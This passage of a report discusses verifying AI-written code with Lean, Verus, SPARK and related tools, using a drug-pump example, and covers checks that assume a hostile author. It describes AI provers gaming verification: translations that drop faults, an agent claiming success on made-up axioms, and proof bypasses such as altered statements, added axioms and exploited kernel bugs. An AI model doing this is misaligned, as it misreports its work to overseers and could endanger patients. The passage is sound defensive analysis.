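Python numbers list elements from 0, so the loop skips the first dose. A model translating the loop may treat it as an ordinary sum and write the usual recursive definition, in which the total is the first element plus the total of the rest. That definition is correct and easy to verify, but the pump still runs the Python code, which omits the first dose and may let the patient receive more than 10 units in an hour.

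This can happen without any harmful intent. The model gets another attempt whenever the proof fails, and correct code is easier to prove correct than faulty code, so the repair loop favours translations that leave out the fault. Danial and Khan also found that the model fell back on the simplest specification when a complex postcondition was too hard to prove. A proof from this toolchain therefore gives the acceptor little evidence about the Python program until someone has compared the program with its translation and read the specification.

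### A query that the user confirms

A narrower language makes it possible to involve the user. Ansible is a tool for configuring remote computers, and its programs, called playbooks, list tasks such as installing a package or creating a file. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe a checker for playbooks called Astrogator. Its specifications are formal but read almost like English:

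```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

The user confirms that this query matches what they want. A model then writes a playbook from the user's original request. Astrogator translates the query and the playbook into the same small formal language, which describes changes to a computer's files, users and packages. Astrogator then works out the effects of both, using symbols for values it doesn't know, and checks that the playbook has the effects the query specifies. A hand-built knowledge base supplies details that users might get wrong, such as the name of a package on each version of Linux.

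The acceptor has to trust the knowledge base, the formal description of Ansible's modules, and Astrogator's own code. Astrogator sets no bound on the length of a run, though the researchers note that the method works partly because Ansible's loops are simple.

The researchers tested Astrogator on 1,260 playbooks that six models had written for 21 tasks, using queries written by hand. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct playbooks (82.9%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92.4%). About two-thirds of the incorrect playbooks failed with an error when the researchers ran them, so the 92.4% overstates what Astrogator adds to a trial run. About one in five of the playbooks it accepted were incorrect.

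Of the 70 wrongly accepted playbooks, 49 came from one task, copying a file from one folder to another on the remote computer. These playbooks copied the file from the controlling computer instead. Astrogator accepted them because the result would be right if both computers held the same file. It reports such assumptions, and a user could reject this one, but in the experiment every playbook that met the query was accepted without a user's review.

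Seven others did something the user hadn't asked for. One task was to create a file only if it didn't exist, but some playbooks overwrote the existing file. Another was to restart the computer if necessary, but some playbooks always restarted it. The queries had no frame condition, and Astrogator allows extra actions by design because a playbook may install a program that it needs. With an untrusted author, the checker should by default reject every action that the query doesn't require, unless the user has approved it.

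Astrogator has no formal description of shell commands, which can do almost anything, so it rejected all 130 playbooks that used them, even though some worked. Rejecting them is the right choice when the author is untrusted.

### What has been proved about Signal

Several groups have worked on verifying code from Signal, an encrypted messenger, and press accounts have overstated one result. Inc. Russia reports that an AI tool verified the Signal protocol in half a day for less than $500, a job that had taken three specialists five months.

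The original paper, *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), makes a narrower claim. Sun, Fong and colleagues verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic that Signal uses, but not the messaging protocol built on top of it. The work took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in model fees. The proofs are in Verus, although much of the other work on Signal uses Lean.

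The researchers gave their agent, CryptoProver, the contracts of the library's public functions and a trusted library of definitions, arithmetic facts and 48 axioms. They also chose the order in which it should prove the modules. The agent wrote the internal specifications and the proofs that connect the public contracts to the trusted library. If an internal specification was too weak, Verus would fail to prove the fixed public contracts from it. The executable code stayed the same, so there was no separate translation that could omit a fault. In the final check, Verus reported 2,031 verified items and no errors.

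Sun, Fong and colleagues say that the 11.4 hours and the five months are not directly comparable. The 11.4 hours began after people had prepared the contracts, the trusted library and the proof order, while the five months are calendar time for a project that started without them. The researchers also tuned their system on this library. An earlier campaign cost $1,452 and ended with the agent claiming 97.1% success, a figure that relied partly on axioms it had made up.

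The result is still strong evidence that agents can now do most of the proving. With a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, the system finished the same task in 62.3 hours for $857. After people had formalised the standard for the ChaCha20 cipher, the system also verified a previously unverified implementation in 15 minutes for $4.14. That proof covers only the portable version of the code, not the faster versions for particular processors. Neither result rules out timing leaks.

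The Signal Shot project aims to use Lean to verify more of Signal, both the protocol and its Rust implementation (Lean FRO, 2026). Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, runs the project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. The project relies on Aeneas, the tool that Ho and colleagues used to translate Rust into Lean. Their proofs uncovered minor flaws in cryptographic code that was already in use.

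Aeneas doesn't handle all of Rust. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an existing Lean verification of parts of curve25519-dalek, for which the team left out or rewrote some code that Aeneas could not translate reliably. If users keep running the original version of a function that was rewritten for the proof, the manual edit reintroduces the translation gap. Another difficulty is unsafe code, in which a programmer has switched off some of Rust's memory checks. Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work, says in *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* that its Aeneas-based method handles safe Rust, while code such as parts of Signal's needs additional tools.

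According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code verified the compiled program, in Arm machine code, instead of the source code. Agents described in Lean what each processor instruction does, then wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography. The specifications and related mathematics came to 1.2 million lines of Lean, and another 5.3 million lines connect the machine code to the description of the processor. People reviewed only the 1% of the codebase that the agents had flagged. This saves a great deal of work, but an acceptor who distrusts the agents should not let them decide what people review.

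Tom's Hardware calls the proof complete. But UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, says it covers parts of the protocol and took four weeks, at an undisclosed cost. The work found no new vulnerabilities. When DeepMind ran the system on older versions of Signal with known flaws, the proof failed and the system identified the flaws. This control shows that the specifications were strong enough to exclude at least those flaws.

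### Closing the translation gap

The simplest precaution is to keep language models out of the translation. A conventional translator such as Aeneas applies the same rules every time, so people can inspect and test it, and those rules aren't chosen to make a particular proof succeed. It may still contain bugs. Three methods give stronger evidence that the formal model in the proof matches the program that runs.

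A formal semantics is a mathematical definition of what every construct in a language does. It lets people prove a translator correct or reason about the original code without a translator. AlphaProof Code reasons directly about machine code, so the acceptor doesn't have to trust the compiler. But the definition may be wrong, and in that project agents wrote the first version. Someone could test it by running instructions on a real processor and comparing the results with those the definition gives. A definition may also omit some behavior, often including timing.

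**Translation validation** checks each translation separately instead of proving the translator correct in general. For the faulty Python function, a tool would try to prove that the loop and the recursive definition return the same total for every list. The list [5] is a counterexample, since the loop returns 0 and the recursive definition returns 5. The method works even if an untrusted model wrote the translation, because the model can be asked to prove the equivalence and a kernel can check that proof. But it requires a formal semantics for both languages, which is a large task for Python because it has many features. If the tool finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, the acceptor still doesn't know whether the translation is correct.

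The easiest method is differential testing, which runs the model and the real program on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Amazon's Cedar, a language for access rules, has its production code in Rust and a model in Lean. According to an AI Engineer (2026) summary of a talk by Varun Pant, nightly runs compare the two on about 100 million random inputs. If they disagreed on one input in a million, each run would find about 100 disagreements.

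Differential testing protects very well against honest mistakes but very weakly against sabotage. Suppose a hostile author makes the program misbehave only when a 64-bit number in the input has one particular value. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so testing uniformly random inputs at Cedar's rate would take about 184 billion nights on average to find that one. Differential testing can find mistakes in a semantics or a translator with little effort, but it can't replace the other two methods when the author is untrusted.

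The hospital can avoid much of this trouble by requiring the pump's code to be written in SPARK or Verus-annotated Rust, which need no separate translation. If it has to accept Python, it should treat a proof about an AI's translation as unconfirmed until a separate check has shown that the translation matches the code.

| Toolchain | Input | What the model supplies | What checks it | What remains to trust | Reach of the guarantee | Main result |
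|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying completions | A programmer's request | Dafny code and proof | Dafny | Generated preconditions, Dafny and its solver | All runs | One case study, on file names |
| BMC-Agent | C or Rust source | Contracts, bounds, choice of checks | Bounded model checker | Inferred contracts, stubs, model checker | Runs within the loop bound | 21 of 43 reports confirmed on VibeOS; 14 Linux fixes merged |
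| AutoRocq | C source and a property | Loop invariants and proofs | Rocq kernel | The property, Frama-C, the kernel | All runs | 198 of 641 lemmas; 12 of 60 for Linux |
| TrustedCode | Python source | Translation and specification | Alt-Ergo | The model's translation and specification, the solver | All runs of the translation | All but 1 of 10 functions |
| Astrogator | Ansible playbook and a confirmed query | The playbook | Symbolic interpreter | Query, knowledge base, description of Ansible | All runs, as far as the description of Ansible goes | Accepted 277 of 334 correct and 70 of 926 incorrect playbooks |
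| CryptoProver | Rust source and public contracts | Internal specifications and proofs | Verus | Contracts, 48 axioms, Verus and its solver | All runs | curve25519-dalek in 11.4 hours for $467 |
| Aeneas with Lean | Rust source and a formal standard | Proofs and invariants | Lean kernel | Translators, formal standard, Rust compiler | All runs | 16,700 lines of cryptographic Rust |
| AlphaProof Code | Compiled Arm program | Description of the processor, specifications, proofs | Lean | That description, the specifications, the kernel | All runs on the processor as described | Parts of Signal's cryptography in four weeks |

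## Checking the proof when its author may cheat

Each of these toolchains ends with a report that the proof succeeded. An author who controls part of the process can sometimes use a proof bypass, which produces that report without a proof of what the acceptor asked for. A correct proof of a weak statement is a different problem, because a proof checker is right to accept it.

### Why compiling the proof is not enough

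People usually write Lean proofs by calling tactics, small programs that construct the detailed proof for the kernel to check. Authors can write their own tactics and change Lean's notation. This code runs while Lean compiles the file, and it can read and write other files. A hostile submission could therefore change how Lean interprets a statement, store a theorem that the kernel never checked, or tamper with the acceptor's computer before the compiler reports anything.

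Lean's guidance on validating proofs distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, and treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes four checks, each stronger than the one before.

1. In the editor, blue check marks appear beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted a proof of it. They show that this proof is finished, but a lemma it relies on may not be.
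2. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind the theorem and its lemmas, so it reveals unfinished lemmas and added assumptions.
3. The tool lean4checker reads the compiled files and puts the stored proofs through the kernel again. This catches theorems that the author's code added without a check. It doesn't validate the format of those files, however, and the author's code has already run by then.
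4. Comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for high-risk scenarios, checks the submission against the acceptor's own statement.

An acceptor who hasn't read an AI's proof about a drug pump surely needs Comparator.

### The acceptor's procedure

Suppose the hospital wants a Lean function that decides each dose. Its own file might look like this, with times in minutes and each log entry holding a time and an amount:

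```
def recent (log : List (Nat × Nat)) (now : Nat) : Nat :=
  ((log.filter (fun e => now < e.1 + 60)).map (fun e => e.2)).sum

def dose (log : List (Nat × Nat)) (now request : Nat) : Nat := sorry

theorem dose_safe (log : List (Nat × Nat)) (now request : Nat)
    (h : recent log now ≤ 10) :
    recent log now + dose log now request ≤ 10 := sorry
```

The function `recent` adds up the doses from the past hour. The theorem is a version of P1: if the total is within the limit before a dose, it is still within the limit afterwards. The author has to replace one `sorry` with a program and the other with a proof. The instructions for Lean's *Comparator* tool describe how it carries out most of the following procedure.

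1. **Keep an own copy.** The acceptor writes the statement and every definition that the author isn't meant to supply. It also controls the build configuration and the libraries that its file imports.
2. **Build in isolation.** Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox that can write to little more than the project's build folder. The sandbox can still read the whole file system, so the machine should hold no secrets. The acceptor must also run Comparator without administrator rights. An acceptor who doesn't trust the sandbox can build the submission on a separate machine and bring over the result.
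3. **Export the bare proof.** A tool called lean4export writes the definitions, theorems and proofs to a text format that later steps can read without running the author's code. Comparator avoids loading the compiled files themselves, because Lean maps them straight into memory, where a malformed file could do damage.
4. **Compare the statements.** Comparator finds `dose_safe` in both exports and checks that the statements match. It also compares the definitions they use, including the basic ones that have a special meaning for the kernel.
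5. **List the axioms.** Comparator rejects the proof if it depends on any axiom that the acceptor hasn't permitted. The usual list has three, all standard in Lean's logic.
6. **Check the proof again.** Comparator passes the exported proof through Lean's official kernel. It can also use nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, but the sample configuration leaves this option off. The acceptor should turn it on.

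Four kinds of bypass work on the submission itself:

| Kind of bypass | Example for the pump | Step that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Open hole | A lemma about sums has no proof | 5, since Lean records the hole as an axiom |
| Altered statement | The limit is 100, or the theorem covers only requests for 0 units | 4 |
| Added assumption | An axiom states that the total never exceeds 10 | 5 |
| Redefined notion | `recent` always returns 0 | 4 |

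Steps 2 and 3 protect the acceptor's computer and the other checks from the author's code. Step 6 guards against theorems that never went through the kernel and, if it uses a second kernel, against faults in the first.

Checking a proof's axioms against a permitted list is safer than searching for forbidden ones. Lean can prove some facts by running compiled code instead of calculating in the kernel, and it records this as an extra axiom. The guidance gives one name for that axiom, but it has a different name in a proof that the security company Trail of Bits published in September 2026. A search for the name in the guidance would have missed it, while permitting only the three standard axioms excludes it under either name. The benchmark filter that searches the source for forbidden constructs has the same weakness.

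Refusing compiled proofs rules out some useful tactics that rely on them. Ho and colleagues' cryptographic proofs depend on two procedures of this kind, so they would probably need changes before Comparator could accept them.

### When the author supplies a definition

In mathematics, the acceptor can usually write every definition in the theorem, but when the theorem is about a program, the author has to supply one of them, here `dose`. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) asked how a tool can confirm that a theorem is the same if a definition inside it has changed from a hole to a finished function.

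Comparator lets the acceptor mark `dose` as a definition hole, then checks that the author's version has the right name and type and uses only permitted axioms. It doesn't check what the function does, and Lean warns that somebody must always review such submissions. In Lean's example, the challenge is to say whether a conjecture is true or false, and an author can define the answer as the conjecture itself and then trivially prove that the two are equivalent.

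With P3, the author could likewise submit the hospital's own reference program, which would be correct but no faster.

The acceptor must also check that the function it runs is the one in the proof. Lean lets an author make the compiler substitute other code for a function. The kernel checks only the original definition, so every substitution adds to the trusted base. The hospital should forbid substitutions in the submission, or generate the running program from the definition the kernel checked.

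If the pump's code is in Rust, the hospital can generate the definition of `dose` itself instead of trusting the author's. It runs Aeneas on the code and puts the resulting definition in its own file. The author then supplies only the proof.

### Defects found in 2026

The procedure still relies on the kernel, and AI systems have become good at finding faults in kernels. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq and two in nanoda. Such a proof derives a contradiction, from which any statement follows, including P1 for Surge. The search found none in Lean's official kernel, but that result was soon out of date.

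| Date | Part affected | Finder | Could it get past Comparator? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Official kernel | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | No | Lean 4.32.1 |
| 28 July | Official kernel, handling of nested data types | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Yes | Lean 4.32.2 |
| 10 August | Official kernel and module system, three further faults | Not named in the release notes | One of the three | Lean 4.33.0 |
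| September | Compiled string function, outside the kernel | Trail of Bits, with GPT-5.6 | No, if only the standard axioms are permitted | Lean 4.34.0-rc1 |

The dates are those of the releases, except that September is when Trail of Bits published its finding.

An author could exploit the fault that Lean (2026) fixed on 22 July only if their code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator keeps the author's code separate from the kernel.

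The fault fixed on 28 July was more serious because it survived export. On 25 July, Kumar had published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers, and the disproof contained no open holes. According to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of falsehood and reported it on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour later. De Moura attributes the fault to a missing check in the kernel's code, not to Lean's logic.

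Nanoda didn't have this fault, but a version only a week old still accepted the false disproof because of an unrelated fault. Jeremy Chen had reported it, and a fix was already available. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. The Lean project now advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both kernels.

The 10 August release notes from Lean (2026) list both July repairs and three more soundness faults. A proof exploiting one of the three could also get past Comparator if the acceptor used only the official kernel.

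Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* reports that the September defect involved a string function that gave one answer according to its definition in Lean's logic and another when it ran as compiled code. Anyone could use this mismatch to prove a contradiction, and the editor showed blue check marks for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was sound, and the axiom list showed that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a fix for a related memory fault about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch within five days.

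Quick fixes for soundness bugs in a proof kernel help only the acceptors who install them. An acceptor should keep the exported proof of everything it has approved and recheck those proofs with the updated kernel after each soundness fix. This is much less work than repeating the whole review, because the statement and the code haven't changed.

### How independent the kernels are

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for having several kernels: a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. That depends on how the kernels were written. Carneiro developed lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, and has proved parts of it correct. This work exposed one soundness bug early on. But lean4lean also had the fault of 28 July, because its handling of the affected data types was ported from the official kernel. Nanoda did not have that fault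 but failed for a different reason.

Breitner (2026) described plans for a public arena that tests kernels on good and bad exported proofs. The arena helps developers find disagreements, but a kernel that passes every test may still have a fault the tests don't cover.

A much larger check took place in November 2026, after Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities around Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof the next day. They worked from an inert export, and two of their checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.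 Those formal proofs also rely on a trusted base, but they address the type of fault that affected both lean4lean and the official kernel.

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions for any result described as verified in Lean. Is the statement the right one? Does the proof compile? Does it prove exactly that statement? Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* goes through the answers for the Riemann proof:

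- The statement was a one-line definition already in Mathlib, which Alpöge had not written.
- Dozens of people compiled the library, and an isolated build at MIT gave a file identical to theirs.
- Comparator confirmed that the statement matched.
- The proof used only the three standard axioms, and nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 threads.

According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), the official kernel was still rechecking the full export on 22 November, the day after the certification. A hospital has no reason to approve a pump before its last check is complete.

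The case shows that the procedure works on proofs far larger than a pump controller needs. The hospital's difficulty is Buzzard's first question, because no established library has a one-line definition of a safe pump.

### Can a proof assistant withstand a hostile author?

De Moura defends Lean on the grounds that its kernel is small and other people can reimplement it. According to a June 2026 Lean talk that makes the same case, disagreements between kernels written in C++, Rust and Lean reveal bugs that no single kernel would catch. De Moura considers the July episode consistent with this, since the false disproof needed two separate faults to get past both kernels. The episode is also a warning, because somebody combined two such faults within days.

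*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* takes the opposing view for three reasons. First, an AI may prove a theorem by adding assumptions that make the result useless to the AI's owner. Second, proof assistants have back doors, such as a feature of ACL2 that lets a user take responsibility for soundness and then prove that 1 + 1 = 3. Third, people keep finding proofs of falsehood. When the post appeared, the issue tracker for the proof assistant Agda had a label for them, with 9 open and 74 closed cases. Experts examine suspicious constructs when colleagues use them, but the post argues that we should treat an AI author as someone inclined to cheat.

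A reader replied that Lean's weakness came from a lack of effort rather than any fundamental difficulty, and later pointed to Comparator. The reply seems right about the first two reasons. A list of permitted axioms deals with added assumptions, and the sandbox and export deal with most back doors. Comparator can't fix the third, soundness bugs, as the July defect showed. Lawrence Paulson, the creator of Isabelle, notes in his Machine Logic post about that defect, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too.

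In September 2026, two specialists in formal methods bet $256 on whether experienced programmers would miss a flaw in an AI-generated proof within a year. The bet succeeds if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and it then takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof exploits a fault in Lean or that its statement is subtly wrong.

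The specialist who expects this has a background in formal methods and security. He points out that companies have strong financial reasons to train models to prove theorems, and that models trained by reinforcement learning regularly learn to cheat. He also thinks computers have too many layers for anyone to rule out an attack, since some attacks exploit the physics of the chip.

The other specialist reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative. He too expects more soundness bugs and expects models to exploit them, but he thinks experts would find the trick quickly. Lean lets them inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel usually shows up in another view. For instance, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean also has to use a few recognisable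 functions. He worries most about a small trick inside a huge proof, and admits he has thought less about misleading statements.

The outcome would be only limited evidence for the hospital. Experts examine a disproof of the Collatz conjecture because it would be a sensation. They won't gather to examine a proof that a pump controller respects its dose limit, since everyone expects such a proof to exist. A false proof could remain in use for years, so the hospital needs to arrange the scrutiny itself. It could ask an expert, or a model from another developer, to look for unusual constructions in the exported proof. It could also require short proofs where possible, since they have fewer places to hide anything.

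### Automated verifiers

Dafny, Verus and SPARK have no comparably small kernel, and new faults keep appearing in the solvers they rely on. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in the solver cvc5 that a company found and fixed while testing its own verifier. The fault, a misplaced overflow check, could invalidate proofs about cryptographic programs.

Much of the procedure still applies. The hospital runs the verifier on its own copy of the specification and rejects any annotation that makes the tool assume a fact or skip a proof. Compiling a Rust project can run the author's code, so a Verus submission needs a sandbox as much as a Lean one does.

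SPARK can use several solvers, but it normally accepts a formula once one of them proves it. An acceptor who doesn't trust the author should require two solvers to each prove every formula. This makes it harder to exploit a fault in one solver, though some honest proofs will fail because the second solver is too weak. It doesn't protect against a fault in the translation, because both solvers receive the same formulas.

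As another precaution, the acceptor can add the assertion `false` at the end of each function and run the verifier again. If the verifier proves the assertion, either the function can never reach that point or its assumptions contradict one another, and in both cases its postcondition may hold only vacuously. This test takes little effort and catches many accidental errors, but a hostile author might still find a solver bug that affects only the formula they need proved.

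Some solvers can write out a proof of each "unsatisfiable" result for a separate checker, much as authors do under the eBPF framework. The smaller checker then replaces the solver in the trusted base. It needs careful verification too, since Cai and colleagues found faults in the Linux checker.

The most thorough option is to do this style of verification inside a proof assistant. Velvet works much like Dafny but is built in Lean, so it can use Lean's automation to produce proofs that the kernel checks. In preliminary results from the Lean talk, Velvet was at first about three times slower than Dafny. After a move to a new framework, it was faster on 24 of 27 benchmarks and competitive on the other three. The talk promotes Lean's own technology, and such benchmarks are weak evidence of how Velvet would perform on a whole application. If the speed holds up on larger programs, though, acceptors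 could have both a solver's convenience and a proof that several kernels can check. For now, a hospital that verifies its pump in SPARK could prove the dose limit again in Lean, since a false proof of that property would do the most harm, and leave the run-time errors to the solvers.

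## Finding faults outside the proved part

A proof that passes all these checks still covers only the code and the properties in its theorem. The finished program usually contains other code, and the proof depends on the compiler, the operating system and the chip working correctly. The acceptor has to look for faults in these parts by other means, mainly testing. For example, AI agents proved the compression library lean-zip correct, and somebody then attacked it with more than 100 million test runs.

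### A compression library with a proof

The library is the Lean version of zlib described earlier, which Kim Morrison of Lean FRO had Claude write and prove in early 2026. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that the conversion took about a week and that the proof is 32,000 lines long. Work continued after that, and *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (CC, 2026) counts about 660 Claude sessions and 653 merged changes between 19 February and 22 April.

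The main theorem is that for any data smaller than 1 GiB (1024³ bytes) and any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result succeeds and returns the original data.

The zlib format has no such size limit. Lean normally lets people reason about a recursive function only if it can verify that the function terminates. A common way to ensure this is to give the function a number, called fuel, that decreases at every step, and to stop with an error when it reaches 0. A proof that the function returns the right answer must then show that the fuel lasts long enough. De Moura explains that the 1 GiB limit bounds the fuel and that a human engineer would probably have eliminated it. In a later version of the theorem, which Lean FRO presented in June, the caller chooses a maximum output size and the theorem covers all data up to that size. Such a maximum is also useful because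 a small hostile archive can otherwise expand until it fills the computer's memory.

Both versions concern only data that lean-zip has compressed. A decompressor also receives files from unknown sources, which the theorem doesn't cover. Much of the protection against faults on those files comes from the Lean language. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives an example from a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The line that reads the first byte of a block includes a short proof that the block isn't empty. The same line in C would compile without a proof, and would read memory outside the block if the block were empty.

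### What the fuzzer found

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), Kiran Gopinathan describes having a Claude agent fuzz lean-zip. He first removed the theorems, the documentation and the links to the original C library, because he thought an agent that knew the code was verified might give up too soon.

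The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, such as decompression and ZIP extraction. It used builds that detect memory errors, and it wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. In 105,823,818 executions, it found no memory fault in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere.

The first fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives. Each entry in an archive records its compressed size, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without checking the number against the length of the file. A 156-byte file that listed a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash, so anyone who could send it a file could stop it. The archive code had no theorems, so this was a case of missing specification. If somebody had required the code never to request more bytes than the file contains, the proof would have failed and exposed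 the fault.

The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on for tasks such as reserving memory. For an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because each array also needs a header. It calculates this sum in 64 bits, so totals of 2⁶⁴ or more wrap around. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but lets the program read up to n bytes into them, overwriting the memory beyond them. This fault was in the trusted base and affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. A fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

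An attacker could reach the second fault through the first. A ZIP file whose size field holds 2⁶⁴ − 1 passes through the unchecked archive code and triggers the overflow. A specification for the archive code would have blocked this attack in lean-zip, though other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the overflow.

The *lean-zip* project had already listed some of its own limits. According to kim-em, a local attacker could replace a folder with a link to another location after the library creates the folder but before it writes files there. Preventing this requires operating-system functions that Lean's standard library doesn't offer.

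The clean result for the verified code is impressive, but it's unclear how much of it is due to the theorems. Lean alone might have prevented most memory faults, and Gopinathan didn't fuzz an unverified Lean library for comparison. 7ASecurity's *zlib audit* (2026) of the original C library lists ten findings, including one of high severity and five recommendations for hardening. Its count is only loosely comparable to Gopinathan's because the audit also covered the build system and supply chain.

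### A verified compiler under test

Two older studies found a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool the researchers built to generate random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so they could compile it with several compilers, run the versions and compare the outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers.

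One of the 11 was CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. Csmith found six bugs in CompCert's unproved front end that made the compiler silently produce wrong code. In one, CompCert evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, apparently because it treated −1 as a huge unsigned number.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. An instruction that reserves memory has a 16-bit field for the amount, but the description didn't specify the field's width, so CompCert could generate an amount that didn't fit. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the next tool in the chain, would reject such an instruction, and it did. There were also a handful of crashes.

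The researchers found no bugs in CompCert's optimising stages, although every other compiler they tested had bugs there. After the developers fixed the front end and extended the proof to more of it, the researchers found no further wrong code in about six years of processor time.

### Verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines. They read the code, tested it with a fuzzer that disturbed the network and file system, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

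| Where | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | A newline in a client's request made the server run two commands instead of one |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool approved programs after the solver had crashed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, though the researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for protocol bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no bugs in its connecting code.

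One of the 11 occurred while proved code was running. If a machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function generated from the proved code used up the stack, a limited area of memory, and the server crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the function needed. An acceptor who runs proved code on a small device should therefore test it with the largest amount of data it could have to handle.

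For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 reported bugs from four widely used unverified systems and found that 12 were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the verified systems were small prototypes and the others were large products with many users.

### Do these faults count against verification?

Faria (2017), in a post to a system safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that a quotation from the study was misleading because it didn't say where the bugs were or that none were in the protocols. Jones (2017) replied under the same title that the verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. That's a fair question, but neither these studies nor Gopinathan's experiment can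 answer it, because none of them compares the techniques using equal resources.

Testing companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Antithesis sells automated testing, and its *finding bugs in raft implementations* discusses bugs in programs based on Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data consistent. It concludes that code is only as solid as its implementers' assumptions, even if the protocol has a formal specification. But nobody had proved that those programs met the specification, so their bugs don't show that a proof of code failed. Both faults in lean-zip were also outside its theorem, but that doesn't help an acceptor who has to run the whole program.

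Fonseca and colleagues attribute the lack of faults found in the protocols to redundancy. Proved code can violate a proved property only if the code has one fault and the specification or verifier has another that hides it, whereas unproved code can fail after a single mistake. Two matching faults seldom occur by accident, but an untrusted author can find a weakness in the verifier and then write code that exploits it. The hospital should therefore expect less protection from redundancy than these studies suggest.

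### List the assumptions

To know what to test, the hospital needs a list of everything its proof assumes. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into formal models of components, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. The hospital can fill in all three groups from records it already has. The proof's axioms and the preconditions of its outermost procedures show what the theorem assumes. The build log lists the compiler and libraries. Tracing one request from the button to the motor shows where data passes through code or equipment that has no theorem.

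Each assumption gets an owner, who learns of any change to that component and repeats its test. The AI that wrote the code shouldn't own any of them. For the pump, the list might begin like this:

| Assumption | Owner | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler preserves the meaning of the code | Software engineer | Compile with two unrelated compilers and compare the outputs |
| The runtime reserves as much memory as the program requests | Software engineer | Request 0 bytes, the largest possible number, and more than the device has |
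| Library functions meet their contracts | Software engineer | Check the contracts on generated inputs |
| Each log entry survives a loss of power | Systems engineer | Cut the power at many points during a write |
| The processor and memory work as documented | Hardware engineer | Run self-tests and deliberately change bits in memory |
| The clock does not run fast or go backward | Hardware engineer | Compare it with a reference clock for several days |
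| The button sends one signal for each press | Clinical engineer | Hold it down, press it rapidly, and disconnect it |
| Each motor step delivers the assumed volume | Clinical engineer | Weigh the liquid that comes out |
| The verifier reports a failure when it fails | Verification engineer | Submit a false statement, and stop the solver halfway |

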